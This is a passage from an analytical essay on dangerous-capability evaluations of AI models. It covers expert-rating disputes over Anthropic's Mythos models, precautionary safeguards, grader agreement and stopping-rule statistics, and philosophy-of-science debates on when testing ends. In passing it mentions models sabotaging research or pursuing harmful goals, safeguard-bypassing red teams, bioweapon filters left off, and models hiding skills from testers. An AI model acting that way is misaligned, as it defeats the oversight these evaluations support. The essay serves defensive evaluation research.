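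MCNAIR also suspected that an automated test of designing biological sequences underestimated Mythos 5.1. The model had matched top human performers on the test. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). MCNAIR priced those tokens at about $50, which it estimated a specialist would earn in 12 to 20 minutes. Overall, it estimated that the people had between 2 and 10 times the model's resources.

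A larger budget might therefore have shown that the model could beat the best people at this task. That alone would not have put it over CB-2, since the red teamers' main concerns were its poor strategy and lack of original ideas. But Anthropic's conclusion would then have depended even more on those few experts. MCNAIR recommended giving the model more computing time, or publishing how its score changed as the budget grew.

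MCNAIR's third criticism was that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence. The company had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine other risks, including autonomy. At a minimum, MCNAIR wanted an independent assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision and get answers to follow-up questions. It cited SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example.

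METR's work on Opus 4.6 shows why such access matters. Anyone could read in the system card that five people had first given a different answer and that Anthropic had contacted them. But METR learned from Anthropic's private correspondence about the missing answer, the exact answer options and the survey's title. MCNAIR worked from public evidence, so it could not have found similar problems in the ratings of Mythos 5.1.

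Access doesn't make a reviewer fully independent. SecureBio designed some of the biological tests that Anthropic uses, so when it reviews the company's conclusions it may have to judge evidence from its own tests. METR's agreement gave Anthropic the right to veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto of the whole review.

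Better access also can't make up for too few experts. A reviewer could check whether Anthropic had reported the three chemists' ratings accurately, but would need more testing to learn what another ten chemists would have found.

### Acting on the worse reading

When developers can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, they can apply that threshold's safeguards without claiming that it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 after the model's test results improved. It activated its ASL-3 protections, including measures to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called this "a precautionary decision". It later took the same approach to the CB-1 threshold for the Mythos models.

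With Opus 4.6, this kind of precaution required little extra work. AI R&D-4 called for a security standard that Anthropic already applied to the model, and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write such reports for frontier models more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on difficult, subjective judgements about capability, and it prepared one for Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

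Anthropic therefore met both requirements while maintaining that the model had not crossed the threshold. A result of 5 of 16 instead of 0 of 16 would not necessarily have changed the safeguards. But the written case dealt with sabotage by the model, which is only one of the dangers of automated research. Another is that AI progress could accelerate too quickly for people to manage, even if the model does what its users want. The risk report still depended mainly on the survey to assess that danger.

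When OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, it took precautions as if the model had. It concluded 25 days later that the model had crossed the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those 25 days treating a dangerous model as a less dangerous one. Google faced similar uncertainty with Gemini 4. Ho and Berg found that Google DeepMind has relied mostly on automatically marked questions in biology. A developer with mostly numerical evidence can be cautious by setting a low cut-off, but once its models pass that cut-off, it faces the same choice as Anthropic and OpenAI.

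Anthropic has been less cautious about CB-2 than about CB-1. Despite its doubts about Mythos 5, it did not treat the model as having crossed CB-2, and for Mythos 5.1 it restricted only the more sensitive biological capabilities. That is a reasonable compromise if the restrictions cover the most dangerous uses. It also means that a few experts' judgement still determines whether the full CB-2 safeguards apply.

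### What precaution costs

Whether precaution is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm the safeguards would prevent, and what they cost. Suppose safeguards cost $C$ whether or not the model has the capability, and prevent an expected loss of $L$ if it does. If $p$ is the probability that the model has the capability, the safeguards are worth applying when

$$pL > C$$

If safeguards would prevent a loss 50 times their cost, they are justified at any probability above 2%. An employee's answer of "below 50%" barely helps with such a decision, which is another reason to include METR's suggested option for chances below 1%. Philosophers discuss the harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim under the term "inductive risk".

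Safeguards in biology can hinder beneficial research because it uses much of the same knowledge as dangerous research. Claude Fable 5 restricts "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic acknowledged that information useful for a weapon could also help someone develop a vaccine. It also banned working scientists in five cases where their use of Claude could have supported weapons development, although it could not say that they intended harm. Those bans followed investigations of particular users, whereas a general restriction also affects researchers nobody has reason to suspect. Developers can reduce the effect on legitimate research by blocking only the most dangerous tasks or by giving vetted researchers wider access.

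Treating a model as dangerous as a precaution also protects less if the safeguards have gaps. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with its ASL-3 classifiers, which block help with biological weapons. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

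Withholding a model from the public may not help much if the danger comes from automated AI research, because a dangerous acceleration of research would begin inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it did not intend to release. But by Axios' account of the company's August risk report, staff already used the model heavily for coding and other work. Precautions against this danger need to cover internal use, for example by limiting which projects the model can work on or how much computing power it can use without approval.

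Precaution can also weaken the incentive to find out what a model can do. Once a developer has put the stronger safeguards in place, further tests may seem unnecessary, and it may keep restricting useful work without learning whether the restrictions are needed. Developers should therefore distinguish models they have shown to be over a threshold from those they are only treating as if they were. For the latter, they should also state what evidence would justify lifting the safeguards, and keep looking for it.

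## Deciding when a test is done

Because time and money are usually limited, testers must decide separately whether they have done enough of four things: training the graders, collecting grades for each response, running the model, and trying to elicit its best performance. Extra work on one rarely makes up for too little on another. If a grader misreads the rubric, for example, running the model more times won't correct the error. Adding expert graders also can't show what the model would have done with better tools.

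### Training graders to an agreement target

A common way to train graders is to have them score a pilot set of responses, measure their agreement, discuss the differences, and repeat with new responses until kappa reaches a target such as 0.80. This method is weak because it stops at the first success, which may be luck.

Suppose two graders have a true kappa of 0.70, meaning the value they would get over a very large number of responses. On a pilot set of 80 responses, half of which pass, the standard error of kappa is about 0.08. The target of 0.80 is 1.25 standard errors above their true value, so they have about an 11% chance of reaching it in any one round. If they learn nothing between rounds, their chance of reaching it at least once in five independent rounds is

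$$1 - (1 - 0.106)^5 \approx 0.43$$

Kappa would average about 0.84 in the round they pass, so the team would report excellent agreement even though its graders had not improved. A team whose graders had improved could report the same figure.

A stricter rule is to require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 0.80. With 80 balanced responses, the graders can then disagree on at most four. Graders with a true kappa of 0.70 would pass in about 2% of five-round attempts. Graders with a true kappa of 0.90 would pass a given round about 63% of the time, so most would need only one or two rounds.

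Each round needs new responses, because graders who see the old ones again may remember what they agreed. Each set of responses also needs enough passing ones to show whether the graders recognise a success, and some of the responses need reference scores from experts.

The team should set the maximum number of rounds in advance. If the graders still haven't reached the target by then, a clearer rubric or a different grader is more likely to help than another round.

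### How many grades each response needs

Once the graders are ready, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average score. If one grader's scores have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ graders has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, as in the intraclass correlation. Averaging $k$ independent grades leaves the real variation unchanged and divides the variation due to grading error by $k$, which gives the formula. If a single grader's reliability is 0.5, real differences and grading error contribute equally to the variation. Averaging four grades cuts the error variation to a quarter, so real differences make up 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, of the total.

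| Reliability of one grader | Graders needed for 0.8 | Graders needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 2 |

The formula assumes that the graders are interchangeable and make independent errors. In the study of mental-health responses, a single psychiatrist's scores on boundaries and disclaimers had a reliability of only 0.087, so by the formula it would take 42 psychiatrists to reach 0.8. But because the psychiatrists applied different standards, adding more of them would only produce a stable average of those standards.

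Reliability also describes how well the scores distinguish responses from one another, whereas testers with a bar to apply need to know whether each response clears it. On a scale of 0 to 4 with a bar at 3, suppose individual grades of the same response have a standard deviation of 1 point. Two graders are enough to place a response that averages 1.2 below the bar with 95% confidence, but a response that averages 2.8 would need almost 100. That is too many to pay for, so the testers should record the second response as unresolved and check whether the overall result depends on it.

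When grades are pass or fail, testers who want a majority of five can stop as soon as three graders agree, because any remaining grades could not change the verdict. If each grader is right 90% of the time and makes errors independently, this takes an average of 3.3 grades per response instead of five. The rule must treat passes and fails alike, because rechecking only the passes would bias the results.

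### Delphi rounds and RAND's 2024 study

If the graders discuss their scores, someone also has to decide when the discussion is over. In a Delphi exercise, experts first score the material separately and give their reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the scores and reasons, and the experts score the material again. The rounds usually continue until the experts reach consensus or their scores stop changing much.

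Consensus means the scores are close together, for example all within two points on a nine-point scale. Stability means the scores have stopped changing between rounds, even if they remain far apart. Suppose eight experts score a plan 2, 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7 and 8. In the second round they give 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and they repeat those scores in the third. Opinion is now stable but divided, with four experts at 3 and four at 6 or 7.

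I think stability is a better condition than consensus for ending a discussion. A team that waited for consensus would start a fourth round, and perhaps a fifth, until some of the experts gave in, and their apparent agreement might reflect only fatigue. Consensus can also come too early, if experts converge in the second round but would have moved again after reading one another's new reasons. Testers who wait for stability can report whether the experts reached consensus as a finding, along with each group's reasons.

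RAND used what it called a Delphi method in one of the first large red-team studies of AI and biological weapons. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 12 main teams of three plan an attack, each in one of four scenarios. Eight teams had a language model from summer 2023 as well as the internet, and four had only the internet. Four biologists and four security experts then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

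The experts submitted their first scores before a two-day meeting. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained their reasoning first, then the expert who had given the highest, and then the others added any new points. Everyone submitted a final score afterwards. This procedure kept two important parts of Delphi, the independent first scores and the chance to revise. But the experts met in person instead of exchanging anonymous comments, and they revised their scores only once. Mouton and colleagues describe no test for consensus or stability, so the discussion seems to have ended because the scheduled time ran out.

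Scores fell by an average of more than 0.50 points during this process. Teams without a language model scored an average of 0.22 points higher than teams with one, a difference less than half the size of that drop and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). If the discussion lowered every plan's score by about the same amount, it would not have affected that comparison. But two sets of scores were not enough to show whether the experts' opinions had settled, so a third would have been useful.

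The discussion probably affected the ranking. An extra team of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards started late and finished after the others. Only four experts scored its plan, and they did not meet to discuss it. The plan received the highest combined score, 5.24, ahead of the next plan's 5.11. If the experts had lowered both of the extra team's feasibility scores by half a point, its combined score would have been about 4.74, which would have put it second.

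Because the experts mostly agreed from the start, Mouton and colleagues suggest that experts in future studies could discuss only the plans they scored very differently. That would save a lot of time. But if discussion tends to lower scores, plans that aren't discussed will have an advantage, as the late team's did. Testers could check for this by also having the experts discuss a few randomly chosen plans on which they agreed.

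The study's main limitation was its small number of teams, which more rounds of discussion would not have fixed. Differences between the teams' members seemed to matter far more than access to a model. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their study could have detected a difference of about 1 point, and that they would have needed a sample ten times larger to detect a difference of 0.22.

### When the model has had enough runs

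The simplest approach for automated tests is to fix the number of runs in advance. A plan for 10 attempts at each of 200 tasks takes 2,000 runs, even if the result is clear after 500. The UK AI Security Institute has released a free tool, optstop, that can end such a test early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works.

As results come in, optstop repeatedly estimates the model's success rate and a credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with a chosen probability (97% by default) if the statistical model is right. It does this both for each task and for a whole group of tasks. It then applies two stopping rules:

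- The precision rule ends sampling when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. A width of 5 percentage points means the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 points either way.
- The stabilisation rule ends sampling when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, even if it is still wider than the target. The software fits a line to the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero and not getting steeper.

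If the results meet neither condition, the test runs to its planned end.

A test that stops for precision has produced an estimate with an interval of known width, but one that stops for stabilisation may still have a wide interval that contains the threshold, which leaves it unfinished for a threshold decision. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes the data at that point as having no more information to give. This is a little too strong, because the interval would keep narrowing slowly if testing continued. optstop records the reason for every stop, so testers can check which rule applied.

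Any rule of this kind can stop a test too early when successes are rare, because a long run of failures makes the success rate appear close to zero, which narrows the interval. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points effectively becomes 1 point. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

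In a simplified version, every run has the same chance of success, and the tester starts out considering every success rate equally likely. If the model keeps failing, the interval narrows to less than 5 points after 68 runs and to less than 1 point after about 350. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 50% chance of failing 68 runs in a row, but only a 3% chance of failing 350. If it succeeds 0.3% of the time, it still has about a 35% chance of failing all 350. The default caution is therefore reasonable for a danger that matters at a 1% success rate, but not for one that matters at a much lower rate.

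If a model's estimated success rate is 1.5% and the threshold is 3%, an interval 5 points wide can't show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold. Testers should choose the width based on the distance between the estimate and the threshold instead of relying on the default.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, pairing each of three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rubric from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) with low, middling and high performance. The tests used public benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. Each test completed all its planned runs, nearly always 2,000, while the software recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97%, with an average of 81%. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2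 at most.

These are large savings for very small changes in the scores. But the lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered the extra caution that applies below 1%, which Pilditch tested separately. The plan of 10 attempts per task also left many attempts to cut. A dangerous-capability test with two expensive attempts per task would save less, as Pilditch acknowledges. Comparing a shortened test with the full one shows that stopping early made little difference, but not whether either score was right.

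A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one set of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A test that stops early will also overstate the model's ability if the easy tasks come first, so testers need to shuffle the tasks.

Continuous scores produced the largest savings, averaging 95%, compared with 73% for pass-or-fail scores. Pilditch recommends continuous or rubric scores where the task permits them, because each result carries more information. Testers still need a pass-or-fail check where a single mistake would ruin the procedure.

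### Checking the results repeatedly

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) takes a different statistical approach. It starts from the problem of "peeking", or checking results during a test and stopping when they look good. If two models are equally capable, a single comparison at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If the testers check five times as the data accumulate, and stop at the first significant result, the error rate rises to about 14%. Repeated rounds of grader training have the same problem, but the increase is smaller here because each check reuses the earlier data.

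Arviv and colleagues correct for this with group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials. Testers decide in advance how many times they will check the results, and they apply a stricter standard at each check than they would if they checked only once. Arviv and colleagues chose a version that uses the same standard at every check. With five checks, a result counts as significant only if its *p*-value is below about 1.6%, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. optstop makes no such correction. Pilditch relies on the principle, which philosophers dispute, that the reason for stopping does not affect a Bayesian conclusion.

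The two methods' results look similar. Using data on 206 models that work with images and text, Arviv and colleagues found that stopping when a score was precise to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost, and stopping when further samples added little precision saved 44%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with optstop's because the benchmarks and the planned numbers of runs differed.

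For dangerous-capability tests, the more useful part of their work is threshold-crossing stopping, a rule that optstop lacks. It ends a test once we can be confident that the model's score is above or below a chosen value. If the threshold is 40%, a model that scores 10% needs far fewer runs than one that scores 38%, and this rule gives each model roughly the number it needs. A precision rule could stop at 38% before it is clear whether the model's true score is below the threshold.

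Arviv and colleagues' method assumes that average scores are roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when successes are rare. At a 2% success rate, 100 runs yield about two successes. Testers looking for rare successes need exact methods for small counts, or a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses earlier models' results to choose the questions that will narrow a confidence sequence fastest. Past results may be a poor guide for dangerous capabilities, because testers are looking for something that earlier models could not do. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, notes that when a new model is much better than its predecessors, simple random sampling can do about as well as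 methods based on past results. The survey also warns that sequential methods save little testing when a result is close. Testers deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold most need the answer in these close cases.

### Precise results from a biased grader

All these methods treat the scores as correct. Arviv and colleagues, for example, scored the answers with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so their intervals describe the score that this autograder would give on the full benchmark, which may differ from the correct score.

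The grader in the earlier example passes 90% of real successes and 3% of failures. If a model's true success rate is 2%, this grader will report about 4.7%. The table shows how the typical 95% interval changes as the number of runs increases.

| Runs | Typical 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.8% to 7.7% |
| 2,000 | 3.8% to 5.7% |
| 20,000 | 4.4% to 5.0% |

The interval from 200 runs is wide enough to include the true rate of 2%, but the interval from 2,000 runs excludes it. If the threshold is 3%, a test with a threshold-crossing rule would end with a confident but wrong report that the model had crossed it. A stricter grader could cause the opposite mistake, making a dangerous model appear safer with every additional run.

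More runs are worth paying for only while random variation adds more uncertainty than grading error does. If the testers know the grader's specificity only to within a percentage point, narrowing the interval to a tenth of a point adds little. The money would be better spent on having experts regrade a sample of the responses.

### When elicitation has gone far enough

More runs also can't show how a model would perform with different prompts, tools or computing budgets. According to AISI, tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what AI agents can do, especially newer ones, and some evaluations now take hundreds of millions of tokens. Stopping early where results are clear could free up computing for larger budgets elsewhere. Testers can treat each budget as a separate group in optstop, so that a small budget with a settled result doesn't use up runs that a larger one needs.

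Testers can judge whether they have gone far enough by plotting the score against the token budget. If a model scores 12% with 1 million tokens, 19% with 10 million and 26% with 100 million, each tenfold increase adds 7 points. Two more tenfold increases would take the score to 40% if the trend continued, so a test with a 40% threshold isn't finished unless the people the testers are worried about couldn't afford that much computing. If the scores were 24%, 26% and 26.5%, a larger budget alone probably wouldn't take the model to 40%.

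But a flat curve shows only that one approach has reached its limit. Another team's scaffolding revealed abilities with software vulnerabilities that the first team's scaffolding had missed in GPT-4 Turbo, and running the first scaffolding for longer might never have revealed them. Testers should therefore try several substantially different approaches before they conclude that elicitation has levelled off. A fresh attempt by a second team with no stake in the first team's methods also helps.

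No statistical rule can bound the effect of a method nobody has thought of, so testers can instead specify whose abilities they are trying to match, such as a small group with a particular budget and six months to work. They can stop when they have made at least as much effort as that group could and further attempts bring only small gains. The conclusion applies to that group, and the testers may need to revisit it when better tools appear.

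### A combined stopping rule

Under a rule that combines the four decisions, testers can rule out a capability and stop testing when no plausible regrading, further run or improvement in elicitation would take the result over the threshold. To apply the rule, they take the measured score and add an allowance for each of the three.

In this invented example, a model attempts 400 different tasks once each, and the threshold is a success rate of 30%. The graders have already passed their pilot check. The testers plan two checks of the results and fix their allowances in advance:

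- For disputed responses, they count every response on which the two graders differ as a success.
- For successes that both graders missed, experts regrade 100 randomly chosen responses that both graders failed, and the testers use the upper 95% limit on the number missed.
- For further runs, they add a margin of 2.18 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, because they will look twice.
- For elicitation, they assume that a further improvement could bring twice the percentage gain of the latest one.

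At the first check, both graders pass 60 responses and disagree about another 12. The latest improvement, a larger token budget, had raised the score by half, from 10% to 15%. The testers therefore have to allow for the score doubling.

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by both graders | 60 of 400 (15%) | 66 of 400 (16.5%) |
| With every dispute counted as a success | 72 (18%) | 70 (17.5%) |
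| With successes that both graders may have missed | 82 (20.5%) | 80 (20%) |
| With the margin for further runs | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| With the allowance for better elicitation | 50% | 29% |

The first check ends at 50%, far above the threshold, although the measured score was only half the threshold. Unlimited runs would remove the margin in the fourth row, but the final figure would still be 41%. With perfect grading instead, it would be about 38% if every dispute turned out to be a fail and the graders had missed nothing. Neither change would be enough to finish the test, so the testers need to work on elicitation.

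The testers give the model ten times the token budget and two new scaffolds, and run the 400 tasks again with the best combination. They also clarify the rubric, which reduces disputes. Both graders now pass 66 responses, and they disagree about four. Experts again find no missed successes in a fresh sample of 100 failed responses. The score has risen by a tenth, from 15% to 16.5%, so the testers allow for a further gain of a fifth. With that allowance, the final figure is 29%, just below the threshold, so they can stop.

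This calculation is cautious, because the allowances are unlikely to all be needed at once. But the result depends on the elicitation allowance, which is a judgement. After the other allowances, any further gain of more than about 23% would cross the threshold. The testers should publish that figure so that someone who knows of a promising new scaffold can decide whether to trust the conclusion. They should also have set the elicitation allowance before the first check. Otherwise, a team under pressure to release the model could keep lowering the gain it considered plausible until the total fell below 30%.

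Ruling a capability in takes less work than ruling it out, because better elicitation can only raise the model's best score. If both graders had passed 180 of the 400 responses (45%), the testers would need no allowance for elicitation. They could count every disputed response as a fail and have experts recheck 60 of the passes. If the experts found no mistakes, the testers could be 95% confident that at most about nine of the 180 were wrong. That would leave 171 successes (43%), or about 37% after subtracting the margin for further runs. The model would be over the threshold, and the testers could stop at the first check.

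Sometimes the deadline arrives while the final figure is still above the threshold. The testers then have to report that they could not rule the capability out, and say which allowance kept the figure there. If it was the allowance for elicitation, the developer will know that hiring more graders would not have settled the question.

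## What philosophers of science say about when to stop testing

Even a stopping rule written in advance depends on judgements that cannot be calculated, such as how much a score could still rise with better elicitation. Philosophers and historians of science have argued about similar judgements for decades. They wrote mainly about physics, statistics and toxicology, so the lessons for AI tests are inferences from their work. The one exception is the Bayesian argument about stopping, which Pilditch applies directly to AI tests in optstop.

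### How physicists decide that an experiment is over

Peter Galison's book *How Experiments End* (1987) examines how physicists come to accept a result as real. One of its cases is the search for weak neutral currents in the early 1970s. When neutrinos in these experiments struck matter, they usually turned into particles called muons. In a neutral-current event, the neutrino would remain a neutrino, so the detector would record debris but no muon. Earlier experiments on particle decays had set such low limits on neutral currents that they seemed not to exist, as Galison recounts in *First neutral-current experiments* (1983).

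Two groups then found neutral currents, and both had trouble deciding whether to believe the result. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin summarises their difficulties in his *Review of How Experiments End* (1988). One group photographed particle tracks in Gargamelle, a large chamber at the European laboratory CERN. Neutrons could produce tracks that looked like neutral currents, so the group spent much of its effort showing that neutrons couldn't explain the events. A single photograph of a neutrino scattering off an electron convinced some members, while others were convinced because the events had a different spatial distribution from the neutron background.

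The other group, E1A, had found early evidence for neutral currents but then came to believe it had not seen them. Other particles were getting through a shield that was supposed to stop everything except muons. The detector counted these particles as muons, so the group was throwing out real neutral-current events. A complex computer simulation eventually corrected the error, and colleagues joked that E1A had discovered "alternating" neutral currents. One member, David Cline, wrote in an internal memo, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away."

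Galison argues that such results become convincing as they become more direct and more stable. Physicists make a result more direct by ruling out other explanations, such as stray neutrons. They show that it is stable by changing the conditions and the method of analysis and finding that the result still holds.

Experimenters may also stop when a result matches their expectations. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a property of magnetised iron called the gyromagnetic ratio, and stopped looking for errors when they got a value of 1, which their theory predicted. The accepted value is close to 2. Franklin still thinks it reasonable to stop looking for errors once a result agrees with theory or with earlier measurements. But his own review describes a quantity in the decay of particles called kaons for which the average of the measurements before 1973 differs from the average afterwards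 by eight standard deviations. Some of the experimenters must have missed an error, and a group that stops checking when its result matches earlier ones is likely to repeat their error.

Reviewers disagreed about how well Galison had explained why experiments end. Hacking (1990), in *Review of How Experiments End*, places him between philosophers who treat evidence as purely logical support and sociologists who think experiments end when people settle their differences. In *Review of How Experiments End* (1991), the sociologist David Bloor finds Galison's general answer much less convincing than the book's technical history. Franklin accepts that directness and stability are good reasons to believe a result, but complains that Galison hardly explains why.

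Applied to AI tests, Galison's account suggests that agreement is too weak a reason to stop grading. Graders who agree that a model's plan would work have not ruled out other explanations for their verdict, such as fluent writing that hides a fatal mistake. The result would be more stable if it held up with new graders, a reworded rubric and a different scaffold. The Einstein–de Haas case is also a warning against checking surprising results thoroughly and expected ones hardly at all. Anthropic did something similar in its Claude Opus 4.6 survey when it followed up only the alarming answers.

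### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins sees a deeper problem: experimenters know that a result is correct because a good instrument produced it, but they know that the instrument is good because it produces correct results. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress (Franklin, 1999, *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*).

Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. Around 1970, the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and saw nothing. Either Weber's detector was faulty or the others were, depending on whether the waves were as strong as he claimed. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether there were waves, but they disagreed about what a good detector should find.

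By 1975, physicists had reached a consensus that Weber was wrong. Collins argues that only an agreement from outside the experiment can break such a circle, for example a shared view of which scientists are competent. Franklin disagrees. An article in Nautilus describes specific evidence that Weber's critics had against him. For example, he had reported simultaneous signals in two sets of data that were recorded four hours apart.

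Franklin also argues that physicists can escape the regress by calibrating an instrument, which means feeding it a known signal and checking that it responds. Weber's critics did this with pulses of energy. Collins replies that calibration works only if the artificial signal resembles the real one, and that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by denying the resemblance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin answers that the gravitational-wave case is unusual and that the artificial signal is clearly adequate in most experiments.

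Collins describes a case in which the regress causes no trouble. Scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser often failed, but they never doubted that it could work and could always tell when one was working. The regress is therefore most serious when nobody has an independent way to recognise success. The physicists' calibration may also be less independent than Franklin suggests. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists calibrate the detectors partly with data from the collisions they are measuring. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) concludes that this complicates Franklin's position without proving Collins right.

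Dangerous-capability tests differ in how easily testers can check the result. A cyberattack test resembles the laser case, because an exploit either opens the computer or doesn't. A test of whether a model's idea for a weapon is new and workable is closer to the search for gravitational waves, because nobody can safely build the weapon to find out. If testers choose graders who agree with trusted experts, and trust those experts because they agree with one another, high agreement ends the argument, as Collins describes, but doesn't show that the grades are right.

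Mixing known successes into the material graders review is a form of calibration. As with Weber's detector, it works only if the known successes resemble those a new model might produce. Graders who recognise a textbook method may still miss an unfamiliar one.

Elicitation is circular in the same way. When a model fails a test, the failure alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the capability or the testers' methods are poor. Testers could check their methods by training a model to hide a harmless skill and asking a separate team to uncover it. If that team fails, finding no dangerous skill in another model would not be very reassuring.

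### Nine successes and three failures

Statisticians disagree about whether the reason for ending a test affects what the data show. Suppose a model gets nine successes and three failures, and the testers want to know whether its true success rate, $p$, is above 50%. They could have planned exactly 12 runs, or planned to stop at the third failure. Either plan could have produced the same runs in the same order.

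A one-sided p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if the true rate were 50%. With 12 planned runs, that means at least nine successes:

$$\frac{220 + 66 + 12 + 1}{4096} \approx 0.073$$

If the test runs until the third failure, a result at least as favourable is one that takes 12 runs or more. This happens when the first 11 runs contain at most two failures:

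$$\frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2048} \approx 0.033$$

The result is significant at the usual 5% level under the second plan but not under the first. This is because the p-value includes the probabilities of results that did not occur, and the two plans allow different results.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed result for each possible value of $p$. It is $220\,p^9(1-p)^3$ with 12 planned runs and $55\,p^9(1-p)^3$ when testing stops at the third failure. The second constant is smaller because the third failure must come last under that plan, which allows fewer orders of successes and failures. But the first likelihood is four times the second for every value of $p$, so the result supports any one success rate over another to the same degree under both plans.

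Under the likelihood principle, the two results are therefore equally strong evidence about $p$. The statistician Allan Birnbaum discussed the principle in a classic 1962 paper. In *"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Mayo describes the principle as the view that all the information in the data lies in the likelihood ratio, provided that the statistical model is right.

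Bayesian statistics follows this principle. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each possible success rate and updates it using the likelihood. The constants 220 and 55 cancel out. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is above 50% is about 95% under either plan. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* defends this result and concludes that researchers may monitor their evidence and stop when it is strong enough.

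### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

The main objection is that a determined experimenter could exploit this freedom. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo imagines a researcher who keeps adding trials after failing to get an impressive result. At trial 169, the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is just significant at the 5% level. If there were no real effect and the researcher checked after every trial, the probability of a significant result by then would be about 40%, and it would approach 100% with unlimited trials.

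Critics of conventional statistics find it absurd that a researcher's private intentions about when to stop testing should change the strength of the evidence. Mayo calls this the argument from intentions and rejects it. In her view, the stopping rule matters because it changes how often the procedure leads to mistakes. She holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. A procedure that is almost certain to produce a significant result eventually is not a severe test.

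In the example of nine successes, the test that runs until the third failure is more severe than the test with 12 planned runs. If the true success rate were only 50%, the first test would give a less favourable result about 97% of the time, and the second about 93%.

Bayesians can reply that the data already reflect how long the researcher kept testing. An average 1.96 standard errors from zero after 169 trials implies an effect only about 0.15 times the standard deviation of a single measurement. Suppose a Bayesian thinks there is an even chance of no effect, and otherwise expects effects about as large as that standard deviation. A result of 1.96 standard errors then favours a real effect by about two to one after four trials, but favours *no* effect by about two to one after 169.

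The Bayesian also can't be certain of ending up with a particular belief. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discuss a proof of this in *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (online 2022). The basic idea is that a Bayesian's probability for a claim before an experiment equals the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. No experiment is therefore guaranteed to raise that probability. For example, if someone initially gives a false claim a 50% chance, even unlimited testing has at most about an 11% chance of ever raising that to 90%, averaged over the ways they thought the claim might be false.

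This protection can fail if the prior spreads belief evenly over an infinite range of values, as some common priors do. It also depends on whose prior is used. An outside reader may share the tester's statistical model but find the tester's prior implausible, so Kadane and colleagues also consider what such a reader could conclude. Outside readers are in this position when a developer tests its own model and expects it to be safe.

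Some Bayesians can take the stopping rule into account. In *A Bayesian way to make stopping rules matter* (2003), Daniel Steel shows that it affects some proposed measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. One such measure takes the hypothesis's probability given the observed result and subtracts its probability given any other result. With the same even prior, the nine successes score about 49 percentage points under the plan for 12 runs and 46 under the other plan, the reverse of the order suggested by the p-values. Steel notes that accepting such measures means giving up two other useful Bayesian principles.

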